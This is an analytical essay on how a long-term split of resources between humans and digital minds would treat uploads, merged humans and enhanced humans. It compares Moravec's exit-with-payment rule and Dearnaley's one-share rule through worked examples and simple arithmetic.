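# Uploads, Merged Humans and Enhanced Humans in a Resource Split Between Humans and Digital Minds

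## Dividing the future's resources between humans and digital minds

A resource split is a plan for the long-term future in which humans keep part of everything civilisation could ever use, from land on Earth to the energy of distant stars, and digital minds receive the rest. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. If digital minds come to exist, they could quickly outnumber people, and several philosophers and risk researchers have proposed a split as a settlement that would leave both groups well off. These proposals divide resources between two groups, but some future people would not fit clearly into either, because they had moved their minds into computers, joined their brains to machines, or altered themselves far beyond anything now human.

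### Four kinds of mind

Engineers could design a digital mind from scratch, such as a conscious AI that runs a hospital's schedules and has wishes about how its own existence goes. An upload is also a digital mind, but it copies a particular human's brain or psychology closely enough to think and act as that person did. For example, technicians might preserve and scan a retired teacher's brain after she dies, then start a program from the scan that remembers her pupils and wants to telephone her sister.

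A merged human thinks partly with living brain tissue and partly with a machine. For example, a man might receive an implant after a stroke that forms new memories for him, then add more modules over the years until half his reasoning happens in silicon. An enhanced human is still biological but has a body or mind well outside the present human range. One example would be a 300-year-old woman in perfect health who can recall every page she has read.

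Nobody has yet uploaded a person, or even an insect. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, found that no group had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses measured about one cubic millimetre. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Google researchers Januszewski and Jain announced the largest complete wiring map so far, which covers over 166,000 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. They wrote that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". Hobbyists soon used the fly map to play video games, which led the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault to point out, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), that a wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or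 delay.

How close a copy must be to count as an upload is already a practical question. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, and call a model that only matches the outputs a "simulation". In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026 would be a simulation by this definition, not an upload of any volunteer. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, and scans of that type cannot pick out single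 neurons. The distinction would matter a good deal under a resource split, because a convincing imitation of a dead person could otherwise receive that person's share.

### Why anyone proposes a split

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that digital minds could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. Owners of computer hardware could copy a digital mind in moments and run it thousands of times faster than a brain. It would need no housing or food, and its designers could give it a far greater capacity for enjoyment than evolution gave people. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that gets superhuman amounts of well-being from each unit of resources a "super-beneficiary". They imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year,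 which is 120 times as many months of life.

A utilitarian who adds up welfare would then have to conclude that humans should hand over everything and die out once they were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend this, but they warn that people who reject utilitarianism are less safe from the conclusion than they suppose. For example, many governments might respond to mass unemployment with a universal basic income. If digital minds qualify on equal terms and multiply fast, the equal payment falls below what a human needs to survive, even if nobody is a utilitarian. Keeping everything for humans, however, would deny resources to beings who could matter at least as much as people do and could gain far more from those resources.

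Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives humans 100% of resources, policy B gives super-beneficiaries 100%, and policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They estimate that C is about 99.99% as good as B by the total utilitarian's standard and may be "90+%" as desirable as A from an ordinary human perspective.

The utilitarian figure follows from the assumption that value is proportional to resources, so losing one ten-thousandth of the resources loses one ten-thousandth of the value. The human figure rests on diminishing returns and on the vast wealth that digital minds would make possible. Shulman and Bostrom offer it as a judgement, without a formula, but a simple model shows which assumptions could produce it. Suppose a person's good rises by one unit with every tenfold increase in resources over today's level, and the accessible universe holds 10^40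 times today's wealth. Policy A then brings a gain of 40 units, while Policy C, with a ten-thousandth of the resources, brings 36, or 90% as much. If the universe held only 10^20 times today's wealth, Policy C would bring 16 units out of 20, or 80%.

This model assumes a fixed number of people, but how much each human gains from the compromise depends partly on how many there are, and so on who counts as human. If copying multiplied the claimants on the human 0.01% ten-billionfold, which is at least conceivable, each claimant's gain under policy C would fall from 36 units to 26.

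Shulman and Bostrom find C attractive as an early agreement. Someone unsure which moral theory is correct, or which side will hold power, can give up some chance of A and some chance of B for a better chance of C, and lose little either way. They think the later stage is harder, when a small human minority must rely on an enormous digital majority to keep the agreement. One remedy they suggest is ensuring that most digital minds want to uphold it.

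In a later list of theses, which they put forward "very tentatively", the same two authors consider what humans should receive at the least. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest three minimum levels and describe the cases for them as plausible but decreasingly strong:

- Everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, including the option of "posthuman" paths of development.
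- Everybody should have at least one quadrillionth (10^-15) of the resources of the accessible universe, assuming that no extraterrestrials have a claim on it.
- Incumbent humanity should control a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, for example 10%, with a broad distribution.

These levels are far apart. One quadrillionth for each of eight billion people adds up to 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of what humans receive under policy C. Ten per cent is a thousand times the policy C share and, divided equally, would give each person about 12,500 quadrillionths.

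The list also leaves open who belongs to the "incumbent humanity" that controls the 10%. Bostrom and Shulman want everybody to have a good life that includes the chance to become posthuman. Among the benefits that advanced AI could bring to humans, they mention cognitive enhancement and, for people who upload, thinking orders of magnitude faster. They do not say whether people who are enhanced or uploaded would still belong to incumbent humanity. They also think past generations may deserve to count as equal beneficiaries, since building more or less accurate replicas of the dead might benefit them. Such a replica would be a digital mind with a claim on the human reservation, the part of all resources that a split sets aside for humans.

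### Dividing space instead of wealth

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022), Seth Baum and Andrea Owe of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, propose that humans preserve Earth and some region around it for themselves and other Earth-life, and "radically optimize" everything beyond. By this they mean rearranging matter in an extreme way to serve some moral value, such as turning a planet into one giant mind that experiences well-being. Their proposal responds to a thought experiment about a genie that can rearrange the reachable cosmos in any way physics allows but cannot do moral reasoning, so humans must tell it what to aim for. If they ask it to maximise welfare, it may well replace them with something capable of more welfare.

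Humans could keep the Solar System, or possibly the entire galaxy, as a preserve and leave almost all of the accessible cosmos for optimisation, since the Milky Way has an estimated 10^11 to 10^12 stars and the universe has a similar number of galaxies. Baum and Owe add that such a deal could prevent a war between people who want to build the optimisers and people who fear them. They leave open where the border runs, what the optimisers should optimise, and what happens inside the preserve.

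They also leave open who may live there. In their view, humanity can change within some range and still be preserved, as long as it does not go extinct. They acknowledge that if people merge with their machines or upload themselves, the distinction between preserving and replacing humanity blurs, and that the right answer may then depend on how one evaluates these hybrid cases. But they focus on scenarios they consider arguably more probable, in which optimisation plainly means replacement. That restriction is fair in a paper about whether to divide resources at all.

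Baum and Owe cite two earlier works that put enhanced humans on different sides of the split between humans and digital minds. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), biological and enhanced humans live on Earth, while disembodied intelligences live in simulated worlds on hardware around the Solar System. In *Robot* (1998), Hans Moravec suggests that AIs and enhanced humans should pursue their goals away from Earth and leave the planet to regular humans.

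The online post *Sanctuary for Humans* makes a similar proposal but argues for it differently. It says that people now alive have strong reasons to favour any moral view on which they survive, and that this distorts their thinking about what the universe should contain: "It's hard to reason with a gun pointed at your head." A binding promise of sanctuary to everyone now alive would remove much of that pressure. The sanctuary would use one planet or star system out of perhaps a septillion (10^24), and decisions about all the others would be less biased. The argument depends on people believing the promise, since they would still be afraid if they expected to lose the sanctuary.

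The post promises sanctuary to "currently alive humans" and reserves the territory for "humans and humans only". These terms may conflict for someone alive today who uploads in fifty years. That person was promised sanctuary, but the post lists digital humans and posthumans among the "very weird" inhabitants of the future that the sanctuary is meant to be a refuge from. Someone who hopes to upload, and expects to forfeit the sanctuary by doing so, still has a self-interested stake in what happens outside it, so the promise would do less to keep self-interest out of that person's judgement.

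### A pool, a set of shares or a territory

These proposals differ in form as well as size. A human reservation can be a common pool that its members divide by headcount, a set of fixed individual shares, or a territory. Whether someone counts as human has different consequences in each case.

In a common pool, each individual's share depends on how everyone else is classified. If the pool is R and it has N members, each receives R/N. If one upload stays in and makes k copies, all of them counted, each share falls to R/(N + k). With eight billion members, a single upload who made eight billion copies would halve everyone else's income. The basic income in Shulman and Bostrom's example works this way, and they think it can be protected only by favouring humans over digital minds that have equal status and greater need, or by restricting how digital minds reproduce. A pool also gives its members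 a motive to define humanity narrowly, because each person they exclude leaves more for the rest.

Fixed shares remove that motive, at least among humans. If each person holds a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, a neighbour's uploading doesn't change anyone else's share, and whether the upload counts as human affects only whether the neighbour keeps their own. Any additional shares come out of the portion allocated to digital minds, so digital minds are the ones with reason to object when more claimants are counted as human. They would have cause for concern if every copy of an upload received its own quadrillionth. A quadrillion claimants would use up the whole accessible universe, and one upload would reach that number after fifty doublings if all its copies kept copying themselves.

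If a territory is set aside for humans, whoever guards its border has to decide who may enter or stay. That decision can be separate from how much a person owns. An upload could be rich outside the territory and still have no right to run on a computer inside it, in Nairobi for example. The number of uploads matters less than it would in dividing a pool of resources, since a thousand uploads on one server take up little room. But their presence may matter more, because filling a preserve with servers might defeat its founders' purpose. Uploads could also be given partial access, such as visiting rights. Baum and Owe, who want a spatial separation, allow that a somewhat blurry boundary could have value.

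Several of the proposals do not specify the form in which people would hold their portion. Policy C gives a percentage but no form, and the 10% for incumbent humanity, "with a broad distribution", could be a pool or a set of shares. Forms can also be combined. For example, the residents of a territory could divide its income by headcount.

### Equal status and unequal claims

Two principles of equality may bear on where uploads and merged humans belong. Shulman and Bostrom adopt them from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both concern moral status, which a being has if its interests matter for its own sake. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if they run on different physical material, such as neurons and silicon. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination,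 two such beings have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways, for instance by birth and by copying.

If the retired teacher's upload functions and feels exactly as she did, it has the same status she had. The principles give less guidance on an upload who thinks a thousand times faster than any human, or a man who is half machine and reasons in ways nobody else can. Neither functions like an ordinary person, so neither meets the condition. Shulman and Bostrom urge care with minds that are not exact duplicates of a human mind.

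Even where the condition holds, equal status does not imply an equal right to draw on a particular fund. Bostrom and Shulman give several reasons. Two beings with the same status can have different interests. For example, a doctor with one dose of a life-saving drug may give it to the younger patient, who will benefit from it longer. Parents have obligations to their own children that they do not have to others, without thinking other children matter less. People also have obligations to those they have made promises to. Because digital minds are much easier to copy, a society might need different rules of reproduction for them than for otherwise equivalent biological minds.

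Shulman and Bostrom propose testing such differences by asking whether people would accept the same rule among biological humans in a comparable position. They imagine a reactor that turns garden debris into a baby every few minutes. Any society with a welfare system would soon limit its use, perhaps by requiring prospective parents to post a bond, and few people would take this as an insult to the babies. A limit on how many copies may draw on a human fund passes the test for the same reason. A rule that excluded a single uncopied upload merely because it ran on silicon would be much harder to defend. It would also fall under Shulman and Bostrom's warning that people once used similar claims of privilege to justify oppressing other humans. They also don't think that appealing to closeness of community easily solves the problem, since people may have stronger social ties to an AI they work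 with every day than to human strangers abroad.

So the answer has to come from the purpose of the human reservation, and its defenders differ on that purpose. If the reservation keeps a promise to the people alive when the split was made, a person who later uploads is still owed what was promised. Shulman and Bostrom also compare humans to minorities whom society supports at high cost, among them the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos and the British Royal Family. An upload who needs very little electricity doesn't need such expensive support. If the purpose is to meet expensive needs, an exit rule fits well, under which a person who transforms beyond a set limit gives up all claim on the human reservation. Keeping the promise fits better with a one-share rule, under which the person keeps a single human share regardless of how many copies follow.

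## Two proposed rules: leave with a payment, or keep one share

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed an early and detailed exit rule. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he forecast that robots would take over nearly all useful work by about 2050, and that governments would tax robot-run companies to give every citizen an income. He liked the idea of calling this income a pension, since it would support "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". In a resource split, the pension is a share reserved for humans, and the exit rule determines who stops receiving it.

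### Leaving Earth with a payment

Moravec expected voters to keep the robot companies safe by writing laws into the companies' software, so that they would not want to cheat. People have no such laws built in, so a human who became "an extensible robot", able to keep adding to body and mind, could be seriously dangerous. Moravec rejected a ban on such transformations because some people would transform in secret, and there could be "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. He also rejected complete freedom, because transformed people might "routinely trample the planet", whether they meant to or not.

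Under his compromise, people on Earth may perfect their biology "within broad human bounds", which cover health, appearance, strength, intelligence and longevity. Anyone who wants to grow well beyond those bounds, or to become a robot, has to give up legal standing as a human, and with it police protection, the subsidised income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, the person receives a severance payment large enough for "a comfortable space homestead" and may then do anything, without help or interference from Earth.

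The danger to those who stay behind justifies making a growing superintelligence live far from Earth. It also gives some reason to take away the vote, since voters in this scenario control the laws that restrain the robot companies. But it is a poor reason to take away the income. A pension would hardly make a superintelligence more dangerous, and Moravec wanted built-in laws to limit the powers the companies could sell to people anyway.

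The loss of income makes more sense as a buyout, in which the person leaving trades a stream of payments for a lump sum. At 2% interest, a permanent income of $30,000 a year is worth $1.5 million today, so a homestead costing $300,000 would be a bad trade for someone who expected to live forever. Moravec bases the payment on what a person needs to start out in space and doesn't compare it with the income they give up.

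The value of the homestead also depends on the neighbours. Moravec calls ex-humans and orphaned robot companies "Exes", and expects them to redesign themselves continually and compete for territory and materials. An Ex that fell behind would probably be "eaten", with others taking its matter and useful thoughts to use themselves. He thinks this may be the usual fate of people who leave Earth late.

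Moravec kept these passages in his later book *Robot*. Fehlinger (2001), in the mailing-list post *Re*, quotes them along with a new suggestion that some ex-humans might spend their severance pay on fast starships and flee. Moravec also concedes in *Robot* that the comfortable life on Earth "cannot last forever", because something from the world of the Exes will eventually "come back to bite". This weakens the case for a complete break. If ex-humans remain dangerous at a distance, keeping them bound by some law would make people on Earth safer, and a continuing income could persuade them to agree to it.

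Moravec also mentions a softer version. Voters might let one copy of a person stay on Earth, "psychologically modified to prefer staying", and pay for a bolder copy to emigrate. The modification is needed because two exact copies of someone who longs to leave would both want to go. The human reservation would also continue to support the copy who stayed. The original person would give up very little, since one copy would keep the human share while the other began a second life in space.

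### One person, one share

Roger Dearnaley proposes a one-share rule in the online post *3. Uploading* (2023). Society would count only "the original biological individual". If the scan destroys someone's brain, the upload inherits that person's one vote and one set of human rights. If the upload makes copies, or if the biological original is still alive, they all have to divide them, under rules that Dearnaley leaves open. Dearnaley justifies this by saying that uploads once had bodies.

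Dearnaley treats an upload the same way whether it emulates every synapse or is an AI model trained on a huge stock of data about one person, provided it reproduces that person's behaviour accurately enough. A company with enough recordings of a dead man could therefore build a simulation that inherited his share, although he had never agreed to it. Requiring people to consent to uploading before they die would prevent most such cases.

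Dearnaley applies the same count to votes, rights and "moral worth", but it is hardest to defend for moral worth. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If they are right, torturing a thousand copies of an upload is far worse than torturing one, even if they share a single vote. A resource split needs the rule only for money and votes, where it has more support. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their own voting power with the duplicates, so that elections don't go to whoever can afford the most copies.

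Dearnaley's main argument is that people would not accept second-class status for uploads. An accurate upload would want what humans want, and would be as angry as any human at becoming a slave or a second-class citizen. People who knew that uploading meant second-class status would avoid it, except perhaps as the only way to avoid death, and they would campaign for the rights of uploads while they were still alive. Dearnaley concludes that a society must either forbid uploading, at least in effect, or give uploads rights as close to human rights as it reasonably can.

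A reader objected in the comments that slaves and other mostly powerless people have often made up the majority of a society, and that no country lets every human vote. Dearnaley replied that advanced technology makes sabotage more effective, so a society can no longer risk having even a few angry people with technical skills. The reader then wondered whether this holds for uploads, since someone could power down the troublemakers. Powering them down is a good answer to the threat of sabotage, but it wouldn't stop the campaign by living voters who expect to upload one day. The argument is therefore strong in a democracy where many voters hope to upload, and much weaker where few do.

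Uploads could be dangerous even if they had equal rights. Dearnaley stresses that humans are not "aligned", meaning they don't reliably want what is good for other people, and gives Stalin as an example. An upload of such a person could think faster, copy itself, merge its copies and improve its own abilities. Dearnaley fears that, without restraints, uploads would outcompete biological humans so badly that people would stay biological only long enough to have children.

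One remedy would be to forbid most of these abilities, perhaps with an exception for harmless ones such as making backups. Another would be to allow them on conditions such as the loss of mental privacy, changes to the upload's values, or close supervision. Dearnaley wants a legal system to enforce these restraints, run by a trustworthy AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload.

Dearnaley and Moravec fear much the same thing, but Dearnaley's solution demands far more of the authorities. Dearnaley needs police who can outthink every powerful mind living inside the border, while Moravec only needs the border guarded. An upload who has to open her thoughts to inspection and let officials adjust her values might also feel like a second-class citizen, which the rule was supposed to prevent. The best defence is that most of these restraints apply to particular abilities and not to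 uploads as a class. Someone who uploaded, made no copies and kept thinking at human speed would have little to give up.

### Uploading as survival

Shulman and Bostrom don't propose either rule, but several of their remarks support letting people who upload keep their share. They accept that society may owe different things to digital minds constructed very differently from humans, but they say this point "does not apply" to digital minds very similar to human ones, such as whole brain emulations.

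Bostrom and Shulman also write that an emulation can "constitute survival" for the person emulated, and compare it to regaining consciousness after a coma. A patient who wakes from a coma still owns her house and is still entitled to her pension. If uploading is survival in the same sense, the upload is entitled to whatever the person was promised in a resource split. Someone who thinks that the person died in the scanner and the upload is merely a copy can reject this conclusion without breaking any promise.

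Their minimum for everybody, a fantastically good life with "posthuman" paths open, is technically compatible with an exit rule, since a society could offer the posthuman path and require anyone who takes it to leave. But the severance payment would then have to secure a fantastically good life after leaving, and Moravec's homesteaders would not have one, because they have no police and may be eaten. An exit rule could meet the minimum if it came with a safe place to live and a permanent income, though leavers would then lose little more than a vote and a home on Earth.

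Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might restrict the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, even though they have the same moral status as other minds. They also suggest that closely related instances of an AI could hold some rights and responsibilities jointly, much as a person today is responsible for what he did last year.

A one-share rule fits less well with what an upload might later become. Shulman and Bostrom note that some of the superhuman goods open to digital minds might be at least partly available to uploaded and enhanced people. An upload who became a super-beneficiary would keep her human share, and she could also have a stronger moral claim to her neighbours' shares than they do.

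### The people who stay human

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that ordinary humans have good reason to prevent this. He opposes radical enhancement, which he describes in *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), his summary of the book, as raising human abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". Bronstein reports in *Book review* (2010) that Agar includes uploading among the technologies that threaten the human species. Agar holds that human culture, relationships and morality are valuable from a human standpoint, whether or not posthumans would care about them. He also places the burden on those who want to create posthumans to prove that they can avoid the bad outcomes.

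Posthumans might neglect ordinary people on principle. *Citizen Cyborg* (2011), a blog post on the book, explains how Agar tests two moral theories. If posthumans based their morality on agreements for mutual advantage, they might reward humans only in proportion to what humans contribute. People cooperate with guide dogs without giving them equal rights, and posthumans could treat people similarly. If posthumans instead tried to satisfy as many preferences as possible, the best total might sometimes require humans to lose. Neither theory gives much protection to a human reservation whose members contribute little and need a lot.

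Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, goes further and argues that enough enhancement would probably create "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons. The philosopher Allen Buchanan had argued that personhood is a threshold, so extra ability beyond it makes no difference. Agar replies that one scale can have several thresholds, just as a language school puts students with slightly different levels of Spanish in the same class but separates those whose levels differ enough. He then argues by induction that since rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more, there is probably a higher status still. Since practical reasoning can improve without limit, he thinks persons are unlikely to occupy the highest level.

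Agar thinks post-persons might be justified in treating people as people treat monkeys. Most people think it wrong to kill one person in a medical experiment to benefit others, but many accept lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys. He thinks post-persons would also receive benefits before people did, just as a hospital would treat every human with Parkinson's disease before it treated a monkey. If Agar is right, post-persons with unmet needs could have the first claim to the human reservation, and could take it without doing anything wrong. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, he concludes that people should avoid creating them.

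Agar's induction is weaker than it looks. On the usual accounts, sheep rank above rocks because they can feel, and persons rank above sheep because they can reason. These are different abilities, so neither example shows a second, higher threshold within a single ability.

Thomas Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but denies that creating them must be wrong. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat people justly, yet he takes his evidence from a world in which people often treat animals unjustly. If morality required humans to compensate animals fully for any harm, and humans always did so, monkeys might be no worse off for sharing the planet with humans. Douglas adds that the value of post-persons' own lives could outweigh the harm to others. He imagines a god deciding whether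 to add people to a world of animals, and doubts that doing so would be wrong, even though the animals would suffer as a result. People who became post-persons might also benefit, provided they remained the same individuals.

Another reply, *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*, argues that humans have a reason to prevent enhanced people from existing only if those people would harm them impermissibly, which is unlikely if the enhancement makes them morally better. This condition seems too strict. A couple with three children has a reason not to have a fourth if the baby's needs would leave less time for the others, even though the baby would do nothing wrong.

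Robert Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, thinks what post-persons would probably do matters more than what they would be justified in doing. People abuse animals on a huge scale even though animals' suffering matters morally. Beings who lived for 100,000 years might decide that humans can't sustain a thought long enough to reason at all. Sparrow counts Moravec among the writers who are too cheerful about human obsolescence, but the risk that post-persons would mistreat humans is a reason for something like Moravec's border, whether or not higher moral status exists.

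None of this settles what to do about an ageing person who wants to upload. The couple's reason concerns a child who doesn't exist yet, whereas this person exists and already holds a share. According to Bronstein, Agar similarly contrasts racism and sexism, which harm actual people, with "mere existential prejudice" against beings who are only theoretical. A society that took away a person's share because she had uploaded could not excuse itself by saying she was only theoretical.

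Agar has an answer to Douglas's point about benefits to the people who transform. *Weak transhumanism*, a paper defending moderate enhancement, summarises his view that radical enhancement would change people's concerns so much that it would effectively kill off their past selves. This is a serious objection to multiplying one's intelligence a thousandfold, but a weaker one to uploading without enhancement, if the upload wakes with the same concerns and friends.

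### An upload at 80

Suppose Ruth, who is 80, has heart failure and about a year to live. She holds one personal share of the human reservation. A scan that destroys her brain would let her continue as a single upload, thinking at ordinary human speed.

Agar (2011) argues in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* that uploading is irrational because nobody can eliminate the risk that it will fail. This argument looks weakest for someone in Ruth's position. If success would give her 100 good years and she otherwise has one year to live, uploading offers more expected years at any chance of success above 1%. So suppose she uploads and it works.

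Under the exit rule, Ruth loses her income, her vote, her police protection and her home, and has to start again in space. She has done nothing to make herself dangerous, since her mind has the same abilities it had in the hospital. Moravec could answer that she might become dangerous later, because software is easy to extend. That would be a reason to monitor her, and to send her away if her abilities began to grow, but it hardly justifies exiling her on the first day.

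Ruth is still better off under the exit rule than if she had died, and death would have ended her pension anyway. A defender of the rule could cite both facts, but being better off than dead is too low a standard for fairness. A hospital that demanded a dying patient's entire estate for a cheap drug would also meet it. People with no other way to survive will accept almost any terms, so their consent is weak evidence that the terms are fair.

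Moravec's scenario may offer Ruth another way to survive. He would let people extend their lives biologically, and he imagines robot physicians who could rebuild living humans "from fragments or digital recordings". Ruth would apparently still be human if a machine only stored her scan for a month before the physicians gave her a new body, but she would become an ex-human if the scan ran as a program during that month. With such medicine, people like Ruth would seldom need to upload, so an exit rule would do them little harm, but the rule would be much harsher if uploading arrived first.

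Under the one-share rule, Ruth keeps her share and her vote. Her neighbours get less than if she had died, because her share never lapses. If eight billion people divided a fixed pool, no one's claim ever ended and 100 million babies joined every year, each share would halve in 80 years. But a woman whose doctors kept her biological body alive until she was 300 would dilute the pool in the same way, and she might well remain within Moravec's "broad human bounds". Dilution is therefore a reason to limit very long claims in general, but not a reason to single out uploads.

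The two rules differ less if Ruth later decides to think a thousand times faster, because neither would let her live unsupervised among her old neighbours. Moravec would send her away, while Dearnaley would let her stay under the supervision of something more intelligent than she is.

### Children who never had a body

Ten years later, Ruth and another upload make two digital children by combining parts of their minds instead of copying either one, and they raise the children together. The children have human feelings but have never had bodies.

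Neither rule gives these children a share of the human reservation. Under Moravec's rule, their mother, Ruth, took her payment and left before they existed, and Moravec makes no provision for descendants. But the children never renounced anything, and it isn't obvious that Ruth could do so for them. Under Dearnaley's rule, there is no original biological individual to count. In a resource split, the children would draw on the allocation for digital minds.

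Dearnaley argues that uploads should have rights partly because they would resent second-class status. Children made from human minds might resent it just as much, so the argument covers more minds than the rule does. But Ruth could make a million such children, and no fund of human shares could support them all. The digital allocation gives the children another source of income, which removes some of their grievance. It doesn't help with votes or residence, and they could reasonably complain if their mother could live on a server in Lisbon and they could not.

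Agar's reasoning is much stronger against Ruth's children than against Ruth. Nobody has to create them, and people who depend on the human reservation may fairly object to new claimants on it. Society could also require Ruth to post a bond before she made them, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest for parents who could produce babies in a reactor. Bostrom and Shulman also want some regulation of this sort for the children's sake, to stop anyone from creating digital minds whose lives would not be good enough.

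The answer changes if Ruth has a biological child instead. Suppose she froze an embryo at 35, and a clinic now brings it to term. Under Moravec's rule the baby's position is unclear, because the baby is human but its mother has no legal standing and no right to live on Earth. Under Dearnaley's rule the baby is an original biological individual who receives a full share and can keep it after uploading at 18. A parent who wanted a human share for a digital child could therefore get one by having a biological child who uploads later.

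## How each rule changes the reasons to transform

Whether a parent would go to that trouble depends on how much more a human share is worth than what a digital child would receive. The answer changes as digital minds multiply. A healthy person's reasons to upload, the neighbours' reasons to encourage it, and a digital mind's reasons to claim that it is human also change.

### What each person receives

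Suppose that everyone lives on an equal share of one of the two funds. Let R be the total resources available each year, s the fraction that goes into the human reservation, H the number of humans and D the number of digital minds. A human's personal share is then sR/H, and a digital mind's is (1 − s)R/D. The two are equal when

D = H(1 − s)/s.

With eight billion humans and a reservation of 0.01%, as in Shulman and Bostrom's policy C, humans and digital minds are equally rich per head when there are about 80 trillion digital minds, or 10,000 for every human. With a reservation of 10%, the break-even number is 72 billion, or nine for every human. Digital minds are richer per head than humans below the break-even number and poorer above it. The smaller the human reservation, the more digital minds there can be before people lose their financial reason to leave it.

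The number of digital minds could pass either figure quickly. Shulman and Bostrom expect that it could grow exponentially or faster until something limits it, because manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn back the cost. Starting from one million, the population would reach 72 billion after about 16 doublings and 80 trillion after about 26. If it doubled every month, lowering the reservation from 10% to 0.01% would add about ten months to the period in which people would gain by leaving the human group.

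### Cheaper lives

Equal shares of resources would support different amounts of human and digital life. In Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, the same resources support 120 times as much digital life as human life, though the example is hypothetical and the true ratio could be very different. If the ratio is c, a digital mind's share supports as much life as a human's share when D = cH(1 − s)/s, so the break-even number of digital minds is proportional to c.

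| Human reservation | Digital minds at which shares are equal | Digital minds at which shares buy equal amounts of life (c = 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008% (a quadrillionth for each of eight billion people) | 1 quadrillion | 120 quadrillion |
| 0.01% (policy C) | 80 trillion | 9.6 quadrillion |
| 10% | 72 billion | 8.6 trillion |

In a resource split, someone who uploads under the exit rule swaps a human share for a digital one. If she does this under policy C when there are already 800 trillion digital minds, her resources fall to a tenth of what they were, but each unit supports 120 times as much life, so she can support 12 times as much life as before. She would have been better off not uploading only if there were more than 9.6 quadrillion digital minds.

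Under the one-share rule, she keeps sR/H and pays digital prices. Her share buys 120 times as much life as her biological neighbour's, however many digital minds there are. She might do better still if the law let her trade her human share for a digital one, since the digital share is larger when there are fewer than 80 trillion digital minds. She would want to trade back once the digital population passed that number, so the law would have to specify whether she could.

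This constant advantage matters for Dearnaley's fear that people would stay biological only long enough to have children. Dearnaley proposes restricting uploads' special abilities to prevent this, but a society that banned every such ability and still gave uploads a full human share would give everyone a large financial reason to upload.

The society could remove that reason by paying an upload 1/120 of a human share, which would keep her standard of living the same and leave the rest for other people. But Shulman and Bostrom expect the price of hardware to keep falling, so officials would have to keep cutting her payment. She could also object that nobody cuts a man's pension because he lives frugally. Her objection holds if the reservation exists to keep a promise, but not if it exists to meet expensive needs.

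Enhanced humans get no such saving, because they still need food and housing. An enhanced human who crossed the limit under an exit rule would lose the human share and might have no claim on the digital allocation either, since a person with a biological brain isn't a digital mind. Unless the split provided for such people, anyone attracted to radical enhancement would have a strong reason to stop just short of the limit or to upload instead.

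How much this would influence people depends on what they want more resources for. In the simple model used earlier, where each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of good, policy C brings each human 36 units. Making those resources go 120 times as far would add only about two units, or 6%. Someone that rich would have little reason to undergo a brain scan for the money. The incentive would be much stronger early on, when people could only get resources from Earth and nearby space.

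The reason to transform would also be stronger for people who wanted to buy more years of experience. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind can pay for more hardware and think faster, which fits more experience into each calendar year. A biological human can't buy anything similar. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would cost close to twice as much, up to speeds well beyond the human range. For someone who valued the hundredth extra year as much as the first, 120 times the purchasing power could be worth nearly 120 times as much.

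### Who gains when someone leaves

If the human reservation is a common pool and x people leave under the exit rule, each person who stays receives sR/(H − x). Each remaining share would rise by a seventh if one billion of eight billion people left, and would double if four billion left.

When one person emigrates, each neighbour gains only about one part in eight billion. Together, the people who stay gain the emigrant's whole share, minus whatever they pay her to leave. In the earlier example of a $1.5 million pension exchanged for a $300,000 homestead, the stayers, who would also set the terms by voting, would gain $1.2 million for each person who left.

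They could use that power generously and raise the payment until more people accepted it. They could also lower the limit on enhancement so that it excluded people who had never meant to leave, or stop paying for the treatments that let old people remain biological. Because forcing someone out costs less than paying her to leave, a society with a common pool and an exit rule would need strong protection for members who wanted to stay.

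If too many people left, those who stayed could also be hurt. They would lose friends, teachers and doctors, and a smaller community would find it harder to defend its reservation. If only one million humans were left under policy C alongside 80 trillion digital minds, each human would hold 8,000 times as much as each digital mind. A digital majority might find that much harder to accept than the original split.

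People with fixed individual shares don't gain when a neighbour leaves, unless her forfeited share goes back to the other humans, which would give them the same motive as members of a pool. The share could instead go with her to the digital allocation. The digital minds already there would then gain if her share was larger than theirs, which is true once D has passed the number at which shares are equal. Before that point they would lose, because she would bring less than she took.

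Under the one-share rule, a person who uploads remains a claimant, so her uploading changes nobody's share. Her neighbours have no financial reason to push her to upload, but they do have a financial reason to stop her from uploading on her deathbed, because her claim would otherwise end when she died.

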